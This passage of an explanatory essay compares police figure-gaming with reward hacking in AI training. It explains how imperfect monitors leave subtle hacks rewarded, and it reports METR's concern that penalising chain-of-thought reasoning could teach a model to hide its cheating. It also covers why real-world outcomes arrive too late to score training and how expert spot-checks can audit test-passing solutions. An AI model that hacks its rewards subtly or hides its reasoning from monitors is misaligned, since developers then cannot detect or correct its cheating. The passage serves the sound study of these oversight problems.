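Police departments select in a similar way when they promote commanders whose figures are falling, whatever the reason. That process takes years and covers a few hundred people, while AI training can select in the same way over an enormous number of attempts.

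A threatened penalty may deter a commander before he alters any figures. In training, a penalty can only act on a hack that somebody detects, and undetected hacks still earn a reward. Suppose a system makes 100 hacking attempts, half of them crude and half subtle, and a monitor catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Five crude hacks and 45 subtle ones go unpunished. Subtle hacks therefore make up 90% of those rewarded, so further training will favour them.

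METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because penalising suspicious reasoning might teach a model to stop writing it down while it continued to cheat. METR even found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct. A low rate of detected cheating, like a low rate of recorded crime, can mean either that less misconduct is happening or that more of it is going unrecorded.

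### Hard outcomes come late

Developers could avoid many of these problems by scoring AI systems on real-world results, such as whether a piece of software still works after a year or whether a suggested drug helps patients. A system can't easily influence results that other people record long after it has done the work. But developers need very large numbers of scores quickly for training, and real-world results are often too slow and too rare to provide them, just as a precinct has too few murders to judge its commander by.

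*The Verification Horizon* describes the same trade-off in general terms. A good measure must be easy to use at scale, reflect what people want, and stay accurate when systems are optimised against it, but most existing measures meet only two of these requirements. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what a user wants. AI judges are also easy to use at scale and cover more, but they are easier to exploit. Expert review reflects what people want and is hard to exploit, but it is too scarce to use at scale.

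A developer could still use a scarce measure that is hard to distort to check a plentiful one that is easier to distort, as Zimring used death records and insurance claims to check police figures. Suppose a system produces a million solutions that pass their tests, and experts examine a random 400. If 10% of the passing solutions are defective, the experts' estimate will usually be within three percentage points of the true figure. If the share later rises to 16%, a second sample of 400 would probably reveal the increase.

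The same method is poor at finding rare, dangerous solutions. If one solution in 10,000 is dangerous, experts would have to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer would also have to keep the experts' findings out of training. This is difficult because repeatedly changing the system until the expert sample looks good also makes the sample a target.
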